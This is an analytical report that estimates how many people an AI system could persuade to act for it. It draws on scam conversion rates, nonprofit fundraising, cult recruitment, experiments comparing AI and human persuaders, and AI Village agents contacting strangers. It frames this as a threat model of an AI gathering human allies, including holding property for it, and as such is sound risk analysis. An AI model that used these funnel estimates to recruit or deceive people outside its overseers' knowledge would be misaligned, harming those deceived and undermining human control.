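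The units also differ: the giveaway rate per tweet is about 31 times the rate per livestream view, but a tweet can have many viewers, and Liu and colleagues had no data on how many. Tweets and livestreams would have been equally effective per view if the average scam tweet had 31 views, but livestreams would have been over 30 times more effective if it had 1,000. The two sets of data also come from different years, which is another reason the researchers advise against comparing them directly.

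Rates that seem to measure the same stage can differ widely. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceive* (Kotzias, Pachilakis and colleagues) used browsing records from 2023 that customers of a large security company had agreed to share. People visited fake online shops from 10.1 million internet addresses and reached the checkout page from 411,000 of them, or 4%. That's 15 times the rate at the 2008 pharmacy. Many visitors to the fake shops were probably looking for ordinary goods at a low price, while everyone in the pharmacy figures had followed a link in a spam email. A whole household can also share one internet address, and people who reached the checkout page may not have paid.

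| Data | Denominator | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment call centres (Qurium) | People who registered | First deposit, usually $250 | 7% |
| Pharmacy spam (Kanich and colleagues) | Site visits | Attempted purchase | 0.27% |
| Postcard spam (Kanich and colleagues) | Site visits | Running a free program | 8.3% |
| Fake shops (Kotzias and colleagues) | Internet addresses that visited | Reaching the checkout page | 4% |
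| Giveaway tweets (Liu and colleagues) | Tweets | Sender of a payment | 0.12% |
| Giveaway livestreams (Liu and colleagues) | Views | Sender of a payment | 0.0039% |
| Pharmacy spam (Kanich and colleagues) | Emails sent | Attempted purchase | 0.000008% |

Only the first four rows start from people who had responded in some way, and a click is a weaker response than a message or a registration. Their rates range from about 0.3% to 8%, but only the first two rows involve an attempt to pay.

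An experiment can fix the denominator in advance. In one, researchers made scam calls to 186 university participants who had consented and knew that a call would come at some point in the next three months. The researchers used 27 scripts, which varied the story and the way they asked. A large fraction of the participants fell for the scam despite the warning. This suggests that the low rates in the table are largely due to people who never engage, and that someone who is already on the phone may be much easier to deceive. But the experiment only tested whether people could be deceived in a single call, not whether they would go on to hand over their savings.

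### People whom scammers drop

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks or months before steering them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around the compounds in Southeast Asia that run these scams. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them victims of human trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers.

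The researchers divide the scam into three stages called Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, operators message huge numbers of people. In the Line, they build trust with those who respond. In the Sinker, they get the money. At one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the Hook and the Line. Once an operator had won a victim's trust, senior staff took over, much as the retention department took over depositors at the investment call centres. Low-level workers were not allowed to handle the Sinker because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

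Operators had to find out a person's age, job, city, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. They dropped people who had limited means, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts, and people they couldn't build a rapport with. As in Herley's model, a long correspondence takes so much effort that it is worth dropping poor prospects early.

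A payment rate from the later stages therefore covers only the people operators chose to keep. If 1,000 people reply, operators keep 100 and five of those pay, the rate is 5% of the people kept but only 0.5% of the people who replied. Screening can also hide potential payers. Some of the 900 people they dropped might have sent a small sum after enough conversation, but operators didn't find out because the money wouldn't have covered the labour.

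The interviews are better evidence of who reaches the final stage than of how many do. The researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and survivor networks, and the low-level workers had usually handed their victims over before any large payment, so they often would not have known whether one was made.

Without complete transcripts of scam conversations, it's hard to say at which point most people leave. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model plays a potential victim and keeps a scammer talking. In one 28-day exchange, the scammer asked to move to another app after five days, brought up Bitcoin within the next five, and on day 12 pushed the supposed victim to install a trading app. A real person would have had to stay interested for nearly two weeks before receiving a consequential request. The researchers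 knew of no existing collection of transcripts from scams like this, public or private.

### Missing failures and missing reports

Almost all of this evidence comes from scams that worked. The two call-centre groups employed more than 500 people and lasted for years. A scheme that found no victims in its first month would have left no staff, no accounts and nothing to leak. The giveaway data are a partial exception, because Liu and colleagues started with a list of scam websites compiled regardless of whether anyone had paid. Of the 258 websites promoted on Twitter that accepted one of the three main cryptocurrencies, only 121 received any money. An average taken only from the successful websites would leave out the more than half that received nothing.

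Interviews with victims have a similar gap, since they leave out people who replied, grew suspicious and left, as well as victims who stay silent. Kotzias and colleagues note that only a small fraction of victims are willing to report a scam. Of the 206 people who told the *Scam Empire* reporters that they had been scammed, 76 (37%) had gone to the police. That share is probably higher than among other victims, because these people had lost about $97,000 on average and were willing to talk to a journalist. Someone who lost $250 has much less reason to file a report. A count based on police records would therefore miss most payers, who do appear in the scammers' own accounts.

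The risk of being caught is also lower when victims stay silent, and that risk might make a cautious AI system approach few people. The call centres took that risk with tens of thousands of people and carried on even though dozens of those people went to the police. Qurium attributes much of this to the difficulty of pursuing fraud across borders. An AI system with a known developer would probably be easier to stop than a business spread over several countries.

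### Paying and acting

Besides transferring money, the call centres' victims uploaded identity documents and installed software that let the agent see their screen. Some opened accounts at new banks or gave their existing bank a false reason for a transfer. Some kept this up for months. But the victims thought they were looking after their own investments. They also got stuck often and depended on a lot of supervision and help from agents.

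Payment is also an unusually easy kind of help to collect, because small contributions add up. If a hundred people each send $250, they have provided $25,000, but if a hundred people each complete the first hour of a laboratory procedure, the procedure is still unfinished. Money is also equally useful no matter who sends it, while most other tasks need particular people to do particular things.

The share of scam respondents who pay probably overestimates the share who would complete a task that needs skill or access, even if the request is equally well disguised. It may underestimate how many would do something free and apparently harmless, like running the postcard program or photographing a building.

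## How many people who sign up for something go on to do anything costly, and keep doing it?

Charities, campaign groups and religious movements also ask large numbers of strangers for money and effort. Unlike scammers, most of them can be open about who they are and share their figures with outsiders. Those figures include failures, because a charity knows how many people ignored its appeal.

### Petitions and donations

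M+R, a consultancy for nonprofits, collected 2025 figures from 180 of them, mostly American, for its *Benchmarks* study (2026). Emails asking for a donation had a median click rate of 0.59% and a median donation rate of 0.05%. For emails asking people to sign a petition or do something similar online, the median click rate was 2.3%, and a median of 1.4% of recipients completed the action. At those rates, 100,000 delivered emails, including some that land in spam folders, would produce about 50 gifts or 1,400 signatures.

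Signing was 28 times as common as giving, close to the 31-fold gap in the Storm spam campaigns between running a free program and trying to buy from the pharmacy. Most of the nonprofits' gap came after the click. People clicked about four times as often on petitions as on appeals, and about 60% of those who clicked on a petition signed it, while only 8% or 9% of those who clicked on an appeal gave. These percentages are rough because M+R calculated each median separately. The true gap may be wider, since the petition figures come from emails to whole lists or random samples of them, while some appeals went to selected subscribers, who were presumably more likely to give.

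The click is the nearest equivalent here to a first reply. People who clicked went on to give about as often as registrants at the investment call centres made a first deposit (7%). Both groups had responded to something plainly about money. Among petition signers, who had not, only 0.34% gave when nonprofits showed them a donation page straight after they signed.

Opening an email is a weaker response than clicking. VoterVoice, a company that sells software for advocacy campaigns, reports that its clients' emails had an open rate of 39.2%. If the nonprofits' petition emails had the same open rate, fewer than 4% of the people who opened one went on to sign. Some mail programs load messages automatically, though, so an email can be counted as opened when nobody has read it.

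A channel that gets more first responses can lose more people at the next stage. Fundraising text messages got clicks from 3.7% of recipients, about six times the rate for email, but only 4.2% of the people who clicked gave, half the share for email. Text messages still led a larger share of recipients to give than email did, at 0.17%. There are only about 176 text subscribers for every 1,000 email subscribers, and they may be keener, since they were willing to share a phone number.

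A rate per message also understates how many people eventually act. The typical subscriber received 31 appeals during the year. At 0.05% each, that makes about 1.6 gifts per 100 subscribers. People who gave one-off gifts online did so 1.3 times a year on average, so this comes to roughly 1.2 donors per 100. A sender who keeps asking will therefore get many more donors than one message suggests, but will also lose some subscribers. Over the year, 12% left the lists and another 4% became unreachable because emails to them bounced.

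Willingness can also change with the news. In 2025, the US government stopped funding the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. Public radio and television organisations in the study raised $4.61 per email subscriber that year, up from $2.32 the year before. Some of the increase probably came from sending more appeals, but M+R attributes it mainly to supporters who saw something they cared about under threat. A rate measured in a quiet year could therefore be much lower than the rate in a crisis.

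Each dollar that nonprofits spent on letters to people who had never given to them brought in $0.41, compared with $0.90 for letters to former donors and $4.51 for letters to current ones. They still spent 38% of their direct-mail budgets on finding new donors. Like the call centres, they accept an initial loss and rely on later payments to recover it.

### A million members

Joining a group on social media takes even less effort than signing a petition. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) examined one of the largest such groups, the Save Darfur Cause on Facebook, which campaigned against the mass killing in the Darfur region of Sudan. The study used complete records of members' donations through the page and their invitations to others to join, from the group's founding in May 2007 until January 2010. By then, its nearly 1.2 million members had given $90,776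 in total, an average of less than 8 cents each.

The researchers calculated the main rates only for the 1,085,463 people who had joined at least 300 days before the records ended, so that everyone counted had time to recruit or donate. Of these, 28% had recruited at least one other member and 0.24% had donated. Science News' *Online causes may attract more clicks than commitments* puts the number of donors at a little over 2,600. Almost 95% of the donors gave only once, so about 140 people out of more than a million gave twice or more. The average donation was $29.

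A very small number of members accounted for much of the group's growth. Nearly half of those who recruited anyone brought in just one person, while the most active recruiter brought in 1,196. Lewis and colleagues calculated that without the most influential 1% of members and everyone they recruited directly or indirectly, the group would have lost 63% of its membership and 47% of its money.

A person who never does the task may still recruit somebody who does, so an estimate based only on the people the sender contacted would miss these additional helpers. In the Save Darfur data, however, people recruited by other members were less likely to donate.

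Lewis and colleagues concluded that Facebook had "conjured an illusion of activism". They rejected the explanation that people were simply unwilling to give to good causes, because appeals by post typically get donations from 2% to 8% of recipients. The wider Save Darfur campaign received more than $1 million through the post in the 2008 fiscal year alone. The comparison is a little unfair to Facebook, because a letter asks a particular person for money, whereas someone could join the Cause in a moment and never look at it again. The results of postal appeals also depend heavily on whether the recipient has given before.

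Members may also have assumed that others would pay. The page displayed the group's size, so each person could see that there were a million other potential donors. Someone asked privately doesn't have this reason to assume that others will pay, so 0.24% may be too low an estimate for a one-to-one conversation.

The records don't include members' age, income or location, and some members may have helped Darfur in ways the page didn't record. The researchers also didn't measure anything riskier than recruiting or donating. But they chose a movement that should have done well rather than one already famous for succeeding, so their figures are less likely than the scam data to leave out failures.

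### Weekend workshops

The Unification Church, founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, used much more intensive persuasion and asked for much more. Its members, whom outsiders called Moonies, invited people to a two-day workshop and then to longer courses. According to The Spectator (1984), the hosts never left a guest alone and showered guests with attention and compliments. Full-time members were likely to live communally and work for the movement.

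The sociologist Eileen Barker collected data on the Unification Church in Britain in 1978 and 1979, including questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend, according to Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*. Barker's later review of research on new religions, *Religious Movements* (1986), reports that 90% of the people who attended a workshop did not join, and that most of those who joined left within two years.

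According to The Spectator's review of her book *The Making of a Moonie*, 10% of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Wikipedia's article on the book quotes the economist Laurence Iannaccone as saying that under 25% joined for more than a week and 5% were still full-time members after one year. The one-week figures may measure slightly different things, but the later figures are much closer.

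In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed people through a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days, 71% dropped out. Of the original group, 9% eventually joined, which is about three in ten of those who continued.

Galanter's 9% is close to Barker's 10%, which makes it less likely that either figure is a fluke. But Langone points out in *Research on Destructive Cults* that studies done with a group's cooperation can have biased samples, and gives Galanter's work on the church as an example. Recruiters for the workshops in parts of the United States also hid their connection with the church at first.

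Barker used her figures to argue against the popular belief that the church gained its members by brainwashing. Nine in ten people went home, which would not have happened if the church's methods could overpower anyone's will. Her argument is convincing, but a method that most people resist can still produce a useful number of recruits. At a 4% rate, every 1,000 people who volunteered for a workshop would supply 40 full-time workers two years later.

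That share is high for such a demanding request, about 17 times the share of Save Darfur members who gave any money. Much of the difference must come from who was in the starting group. The workshop guests had already given up a weekend to hear about an unfamiliar religion, which most of the people the church contacted never did. A first reply to a chatbot takes about as much effort as joining a Facebook group, so the workshop rates would apply only to users who had already made a much greater effort.

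### Staying after the first contribution

Most people who make one donation don't make another soon. Among people who gave online to M+R's nonprofits in 2024 after giving nothing online in the previous three years, only 24% gave again in 2025. Among 2024 donors who had also given in an earlier year, 66% gave again.

Monthly donors stay much longer. About 90% were still giving two months after they signed up, 81% after seven months, 71% after a year and just over half after two years. They were probably keener from the start, since they had committed to more than a single gift. But their payments also continued unless they cancelled or a card stopped working, while one-off donors had to decide to give again.

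The same distinction applies to other kinds of help. Someone who has lent a stranger the use of a server can continue by doing nothing, and may even have forgotten about it. Someone who has to visit a building each month has 12 occasions a year on which they might reconsider, be ill or be busy. The second person is therefore probably much more likely to stop helping, even if both were equally willing at first.

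| Starting group | Request | Time span | Share who did it or remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People emailed by a nonprofit (M+R) | Donate | One email | 0.05% |
| People emailed by a nonprofit (M+R) | Sign a petition or similar | One email | 1.4% |
| People who had just signed (M+R) | Donate | Immediately afterwards | 0.34% |
| Save Darfur members (Lewis and colleagues) | Recruit someone | At least 300 days | 28% |
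| Save Darfur members (Lewis and colleagues) | Donate | At least 300 days | 0.24% |
| First-time online donors (M+R) | Donate again | Following calendar year | 24% |
| Repeat online donors (M+R) | Donate again | Following calendar year | 66% |
| New monthly donors (M+R) | Let payments continue | One year | 71% |
| New monthly donors (M+R) | Let payments continue | Two years | Just over 50% |
| Workshop attenders (Galanter) | Continue the course | After two days | 29% |
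| Workshop attenders (Galanter) | Join the church | By the end of the study | 9% |
| Workshop volunteers (The Spectator, on Barker) | Be a full-time member | Two years later | 4% |

### Who drops out

Within the same group, the cost of an action greatly affects how many people take it. Over the same period, Save Darfur members were about 116 times as likely to recruit someone, which was free, as to donate, even though most donations were small. Having to pay at all seems to deter people, even when many could afford the amount.

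How demanding a request sounds is a poor guide to how many people will agree to it when the requests go to different groups. The workshop figures show that people in one group may be more likely to give up their ordinary lives than people in another are to give $29. A researcher who assumed that more demanding requests always have lower rates of agreement would badly misjudge these two.

People also drop out over time, usually fastest at the start. Monthly donors left at about 5% a month for the first two months, 2% to 3% a month for the rest of the first year, and 1% to 2% a month after that. At the Unification workshops, most people had left after two days. A sender who needs people for a long task would therefore learn a lot from the first few weeks, but would need to start with many more people than the task requires.

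A delay before the invitation had the opposite association. The longer a Save Darfur member waited after joining before recruiting someone, the more likely that recruit was to donate. Each day of waiting was associated with a 0.5% rise in the odds of donating, which compounds to about 65% over 100 days. Lewis and colleagues suggest that later invitations were more deliberate. Another possible explanation is that members still recruiting after 100 days were unusually committed and had committed friends.

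Their other findings fit either explanation. The odds of donating were about seven times as high for people whose recruiter had donated as for people whose recruiter had not. Those odds were slightly lower for each extra person the recruiter had brought in, so the recruits of someone who brought in hundreds tended to be less likely to donate. Members who had joined without an invitation had more than three and a half times the odds of donating compared with those who were invited. Invitations from friends may have brought in people with little interest in Darfur.

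Social ties outside a group can also lead people to leave it. At the workshops Galanter studied, those who stayed beyond the first two days felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Among those who stayed, the later dropouts believed as much and felt as close to the church as those who joined, but Galanter found that the joiners had weaker personal ties outside it.

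So some people accepted the church's ideas and liked its members but still went home. They had families, friends or partners to go back to, and the church was asking them to live differently. A persuasion experiment that ended by measuring belief would have counted them as successes. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a more convincing argument won't keep people like them, because they already accept the ideas.

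### Do small first requests help?

A recruiter might reduce these losses by starting with a small request. People who have agreed to a small request tend to agree more readily to a larger one later, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. If the effect is strong, a patient sender could get more people to agree to a demanding request than the low rate for direct requests suggests.

The fundraising data seem at first to support this. People who had just signed a petition donated at nearly seven times the rate of people who only received an appeal. Repeat donors gave again far more often than first-time donors. About 0.5% of recruiters in the Save Darfur group donated, nearly four times the rate among members who recruited nobody.

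All three comparisons have the same weakness as the rising renewal rates of subscribers. The first step may only have picked out people who were already willing. Suppose 32% of first-time donors have a 70% chance of giving again in any year, and the other 68% have a 2% chance. About 24% will return in the first year, and 66% of those will return in the next. These figures match M+R's two retention rates, even though giving didn't make anyone in this example more likely to give again.

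To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to make the small request to a randomly chosen half of the subjects, then make the large request to everyone. The comparison would also have to include everyone in both halves. Leaving out the people who refused the small request would make the first half unusually willing and exaggerate the effect.

Petition emails produce about a tenth as many gifts per recipient as direct appeals. A petition email to 100,000 people produces about 1,400 signatures, and 0.34% of those signers donate, which makes about five gifts. A direct appeal to a list of the same size produces about 50. For the petition to match it, 3.6% of signers would have to give, more than ten times the actual share. A much higher donation rate among people who took the first step can therefore still produce far fewer gifts in total. This comparison isn't a fair test of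 the foot-in-the-door effect, because some direct appeals go to selected donors, and signers may also give in response to a later email.

In a conversation, far more than 1.4% of people might agree to something trivial, and then the effect could matter. Suppose 1,000 people would each have a 5% chance of agreeing to a demanding request if asked directly, so about 50 would agree. Now suppose the sender asks for a small favour first, 600 people do it, and doing it raises their chance of agreeing to the demanding request to 8%. About 48 of them would then agree. If the 400 who refused the favour can still be asked and still have a 5% chance, they would add another 20, for a total of 68. But if they stop replying, the total is 48, two fewer than by asking directly.

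## Does an AI lose fewer people along the way?

Most of the rates so far come from requests that people made themselves, or wrote once and sent out by computer. An AI system might do better with the same recipients because it can answer at any hour and reply fully to everyone who writes. To measure the difference, researchers would need to have an AI and a human make similar requests of similar people, then count how many people act on each.

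### A week with two chat partners

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed workers from scam compounds, also ran an experiment. They told volunteers from a university community that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each, over seven days, and believed both were human. One partner was a person with six hours of training for the role. The other was an AI agent that wrote its messages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used GPT-4o mainly for summaries. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app.

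Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew. Among the 22 who finished, 46% (about ten people) installed the app that the AI recommended and 18% (about four) installed the one that the human recommended, a 2.5-fold difference. The volunteers also rated the AI higher for trust in a survey at the end, and they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The study reported statistical tests for the trust ratings but not for the installation rates. Because every volunteer had both a human and an AI partner, the comparison depends on those who installed only one partner's app. If the four people who installed the human's app all installed the AI's too, six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. Chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. If the two groups didn't overlap at all, the split was ten to four, and the figure is about 18%. The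 gap is suggestive, but it could have disappeared if a few volunteers had decided differently.

Even if the gap is real, the AI's way of talking may not explain all of it. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have had more use for the first. Both requests came on the same day, so someone who had just installed one app might have been less inclined to install another. The human partners were also beginners. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and much stronger motives, so 18% is probably low for a professional.

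The experiment provides almost no evidence about early drop-out. The volunteers had agreed to chat with both partners every day and received a small payment only if they completed the week and the final survey. A stranger who receives an unexpected message has made no such agreement. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how well an AI keeps people talking in the first moments of contact, when many leave.

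Ten of the 32 people left because they lacked time or lost interest. Each of them was talking to both partners, so their departures don't favor either one. Counting all ten as refusals lowers the rates to about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. The AI's rate is still 2.5 times the human's, because both rates have the same denominator. The lower figures suit the funnel better because they include people who left before they heard the request.

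Even 31% would be very high among strangers. In the Storm spam campaigns, 8.3% of visitors ran a free program. The volunteers had known their partners for a week, and the partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave the volunteers good reason to assume the app was safe.

Some volunteers briefly suspected that the AI was not human, but nearly all of them decided it was human. After the researchers revealed the deception, 20 of the 22 picked out the right partner. Outside a study, a suspicion like that might well have ended the conversation.

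### Giving away part of a pound

The two models in that experiment are now several generations old. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and far more people. Its human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm whose team had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered the best performers prizes of up to £1,000.

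The canvassers held 1,020 text conversations with members of a paid survey panel, while the AI talked to other members. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Afterwards, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

In the June 2026 version of the paper, people who talked to the AI gave an average of 17.2 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. In a later revision, the gains are 21.3 and 6.6 pence.

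That roughly threefold advantage is in extra money. The AI had a much smaller advantage in the share of people who gave anything, which was 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers. Its donors also gave about 13 pence more each.

These figures also imply that many people gave after talking to a canvasser. In the June version, the AI raised 10.8 pence more per participant than the canvassers did. Nobody could give more than £1, so six extra donors per hundred people could add at most 6 pence to the average. The remaining 4.8 pence had to come from donors giving 13 pence more each, which implies that at least about 37% of the canvassers' partners donated. Going from 37% to 43% multiplies the share of donors by 1.16, and a higher starting share would make that increase smaller. The 37% is approximate because all of these estimates have wide margins of error.

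For a task that a person either does or doesn't do, such as photographing a building, the number of people who act matters more than how much each one gives. On that measure, the AI outperformed professionals by less than a fifth, but outperformed the beginners in the WhatsApp study by a factor of 2.5. However, the donation request was so easy that the AI had limited room to improve on the canvassers. At least 37% of people already said yes, so no persuader could have multiplied the rate by more than 2.7.

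The canvassers normally talk to people aloud, so text was also an unfamiliar medium for them. Part of the AI's strength in text seems to come from speed and length. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, on political opinions, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared.

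An AI that poses as a human on a messaging app has to give up much of this advantage. The WhatsApp agent did so by sending short messages after delays of up to several minutes. If its 2.5-fold lead was real, the lead must have come mainly from something else. One volunteer called it a very good listener, and it had a routine for restarting conversations that had gone quiet.

There was little sign that the AI kept more people in the donation experiment. Only 3.5% of participants left after they were matched with a partner, and the loss did not depend on who the partner was. In two of the experiments on political opinions, people with an AI partner dropped out less often than people with a human one. But only about one participant in 20 dropped out of those experiments, so preventing every departure would have made little difference to the total. The participants were paid to stay, as in the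 WhatsApp study.

In September 2026, the researchers offered people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus, typically four and a half months after their conversation. By then, they could no longer detect an effect on how much people gave. Someone who wanted help months later would probably have to keep the conversation going or persuade the person again.

### Getting people to talk at all

Both experiments started with people who had agreed to take part. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide political persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it, and argue that nearly all research on AI persuasion has measured only acceptance.

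Two survey experiments with about 10,400 people in total tested acceptance. A chatbot argued for a policy to some participants, while others watched a teacher's video or a real campaign advert making the same case. The chatbot was about as persuasive as the videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for a policy on college fees by around 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points five weeks later. The result was the same whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or as an AI, so admitting to being an AI need not make a persuader much less effective, though people might feel very differently if they found out after a week of friendship.

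The chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared newer models with campaign adverts and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative.

To measure reception, Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. A second advert offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, about 102 wrote at least one message, and 73 wrote at least two.

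A person's opening message to the chatbot is similar to a first reply. About 28% of the people who sent one never sent a second, even though the advert had promised them money. This is one of the few direct measurements of how many people drop out right after their first reply to an AI. It can't show whether an AI loses fewer people than a human would, because no comparable advert connected people with a human.

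The 73 people who continued only had to talk. If they responded like the survey participants, about 5% of them, or fewer than four people out of 8,253, would still hold the new opinion a month later. The true number may be lower, because Chen and colleagues found that people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the paid panel did.

Each conversation from the unpaid advert cost $3.68, nearly all of it spent on getting people to start and only about 5 cents on running the model. A popular chatbot would avoid the recruitment expense, but its users arrive with their own purposes, so it would still have to turn the conversation towards its request.

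These conversations cost about five cents each, so they come close to the free attempts in Herley's model, where approaching everyone is profitable. But romance-baiting conversations last much longer, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for an AI model.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary video adverts. This comparison assumes that an advert is only 1% as effective in ordinary life as in their survey, but that a chatbot is equally effective in both. The 1% was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they consulted. With the median guess of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

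They also concluded that adverts were easier to scale. Showing the paid invitation to 130 million American adults would bring about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, assuming, generously, that everyone responded as well as the survey participants. That is a lot of people for a political campaign, but it would be a very expensive way to look for one person with a rare skill.

### AI agents that approached strangers

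Researchers or survey companies found the people in those studies, but a few AI agents have had to find their own. The best-known examples come from AI Village, an experiment run by AI Digest in which several agents work together in public towards a goal. In May 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reports that about 25 people attended the event in a public park after 33 days of work by AI agents. At one point, the agents were relying on a list of 93 email addresses that did not exist.

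Their search for a venue also began with very few messages. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, one agent emailed one venue over 26 days, another sent three emails and a third sent four. One exchange led to a quote of $7,500, more than even the agents' imaginary budget. A library they wanted to use had not answered as the date approached. Eight emails are far too few to estimate a reply rate, but the agents lost more opportunities by not writing to people than by failing to persuade them.

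The event also needed a person to read the story aloud and guide the audience. Schiavo, in *Primary Hope*, describes how she volunteered the day before, after seeing a tweet about the event. She already knew vaguely about the project. An agent emailed her instructions 15 minutes after she offered. She was a capable helper, and the agents had not had to persuade her. She was interested in how AI models behave, and the event was a chance to see some at work. A conversion rate can't be calculated from her case without knowing how many people read the tweet.

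*AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* reports that the agents also raised $1,984 for two global health charities in 240 hours of work, a little over $8 an hour. Human moderators steered them away from dead ends, including a habit of writing documents and progress reports instead of fundraising. The total could have come from a hundred small gifts or a few large ones.

Unprompted contact can also provoke people. AgentWiki's *AI Village* records that one agent sent unsolicited thank-you emails to Rob Pike, a creator of the Go programming language, which raised questions about consent. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 runs, a software maintainer refused code an agent offered.

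Charities that use AI to write to their donors report much less resistance. Givzey, which sells AI fundraisers, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that only 0.1% of donors at participating organisations had opted out (*Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?*). The figure comes from the vendor and covers people who already supported the charity. It also doesn't count donors who ignore the messages without unsubscribing, so the share who remained engaged could be far below 99.9%.

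### How much a better persuader changes the total

| Stage | Comparison between AI and humans | Measured advantage for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Drop-out from paid conversations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | None in the donation experiment; slight in two others |
| Compliance | Giving part of a £1 bonus (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 6 percentage points more people, at most about 1.2-fold |
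| Compliance | Installing a harmless app (Gressel and colleagues) | About 2.5-fold, among 22 people |
| Capability | None | None |
| Carry-through | None on any task longer than installing an app | None |

Any advantage at the other stages is partly inferred. An AI would probably keep more unpaid strangers talking, since the WhatsApp volunteers wrote to it so much more. It might also help more people follow through by reminding them and answering questions when they get stuck, as the call-centre agents did for their victims, though persuasion alone can't give people access they lack, such as entry to a laboratory.

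In the photograph example, 10,000 first replies led to 90 usable pictures. If the compliance rate rose 2.5-fold, from 10% to 25%, the total would be 225. With the donation experiment's 1.16-fold gain, the total would be only about 104. If the AI raised compliance 2.5-fold and also kept 2.5 times as many people in the conversation, the total would rise 6.25-fold, to about 560.

Those figures assume that the additional people who agree are as able to take the picture as the original ones. Suppose that half of the original 300 can take it, but only a quarter of the 450 whom the AI adds can. The total would then be about 158 pictures, so a 2.5-fold gain in compliance would produce only a 1.75-fold gain in pictures. The gain would be smaller still if the less eager people were also less likely to follow through.

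The effect on a task that needs only one helper depends on how many helpers were expected to begin with. If the expected number is 0.1, multiplying it by 2.5 raises the chance of getting at least one from 10% to 22%. If the expected number is 1, the chance rises from 63% to 92%. Starting with 2.5 times as many first replies would have the same effect, and may be easier for a system with a very large audience.

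It is also unclear whether the ratio would hold for a request that almost everyone refuses. Suppose people's willingness follows a bell curve and the AI moves everyone the same distance towards agreeing. The shift that raises compliance from 18% to 46% would raise a rate of one in a million to about 40 in a million, because the same shift has a larger proportional effect far out in the tail. The shift from 37% to 43% would raise it only to about two in a million. But friendliness that gets people to install an app may have no effect on someone who thinks a request is dangerous, and the rate would then stay at one in a million. Neither experiment made a request that most people would consider dangerous, so their results can't show which of these estimates is closest.

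## How many of those who comply have the money, skills, access or presence to matter?

Almost anyone could do what the AI persuaders asked in the experiments. Anyone with a phone can install an app, and the researchers supplied the pound that people could give away. A more consequential task usually requires money, skills, access or presence that only some people have, so even if an AI system got 10,000 people to agree, very few of them might be able to help.

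An estimate of how many can help starts from a base rate, the share of the whole population that has the capability. It needs correcting if capable people are more or less likely to agree than everyone else.

### Money and skill

Of the four capabilities, money is probably the most widespread, at least in rich countries. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve asked US adults about the largest emergency expense they could meet "right now" from savings alone. It was at least $500 for 70% of them, at least $2,000 for 50% and at least $5,000 for 38%, while 18% could not have covered $100 (*Savings and Investments*, in *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025*, 2026).

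If 10,000 American compliers had the same savings as other adults, 3,800 of them could each send $5,000. Some could raise much more under pressure. 61% of adults had a tax-preferred retirement account, and the Federal Reserve suggests that people who would not draw on their retirement funds for an immediate expense might do so after three months without a job. The larger of the two call-centre networks took an average of about $9,200 per payer, well above the highest threshold in the survey.

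In Karnofsky's scenario, an AI system needs allies who can hold property for it. In the same survey, 11% of adults reported owning a business or real estate, which the question listed separately from the family home. So roughly one in nine Americans who comply might already know how to hold property more complicated than a house.

Skill is harder to count. Licences are a convenient measure because licensing bodies test holders and keep registers, but many people have a skill without the licence, and some licence holders haven't practised for years. Suppose one person in 500 holds the licence a task requires. If 10,000 people comply and they resemble the general population, about 20 of them would have it.

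Chatbot users may not resemble the general population. A quarter of US workers told the Federal Reserve that they had used generative AI in their job in the past month. Workers with a graduate degree were more than four times as likely to have used it as those with a high school education or less. If licence holders were twice as common among a chatbot's users as among other people, 10,000 users who complied would include 40 licence holders.

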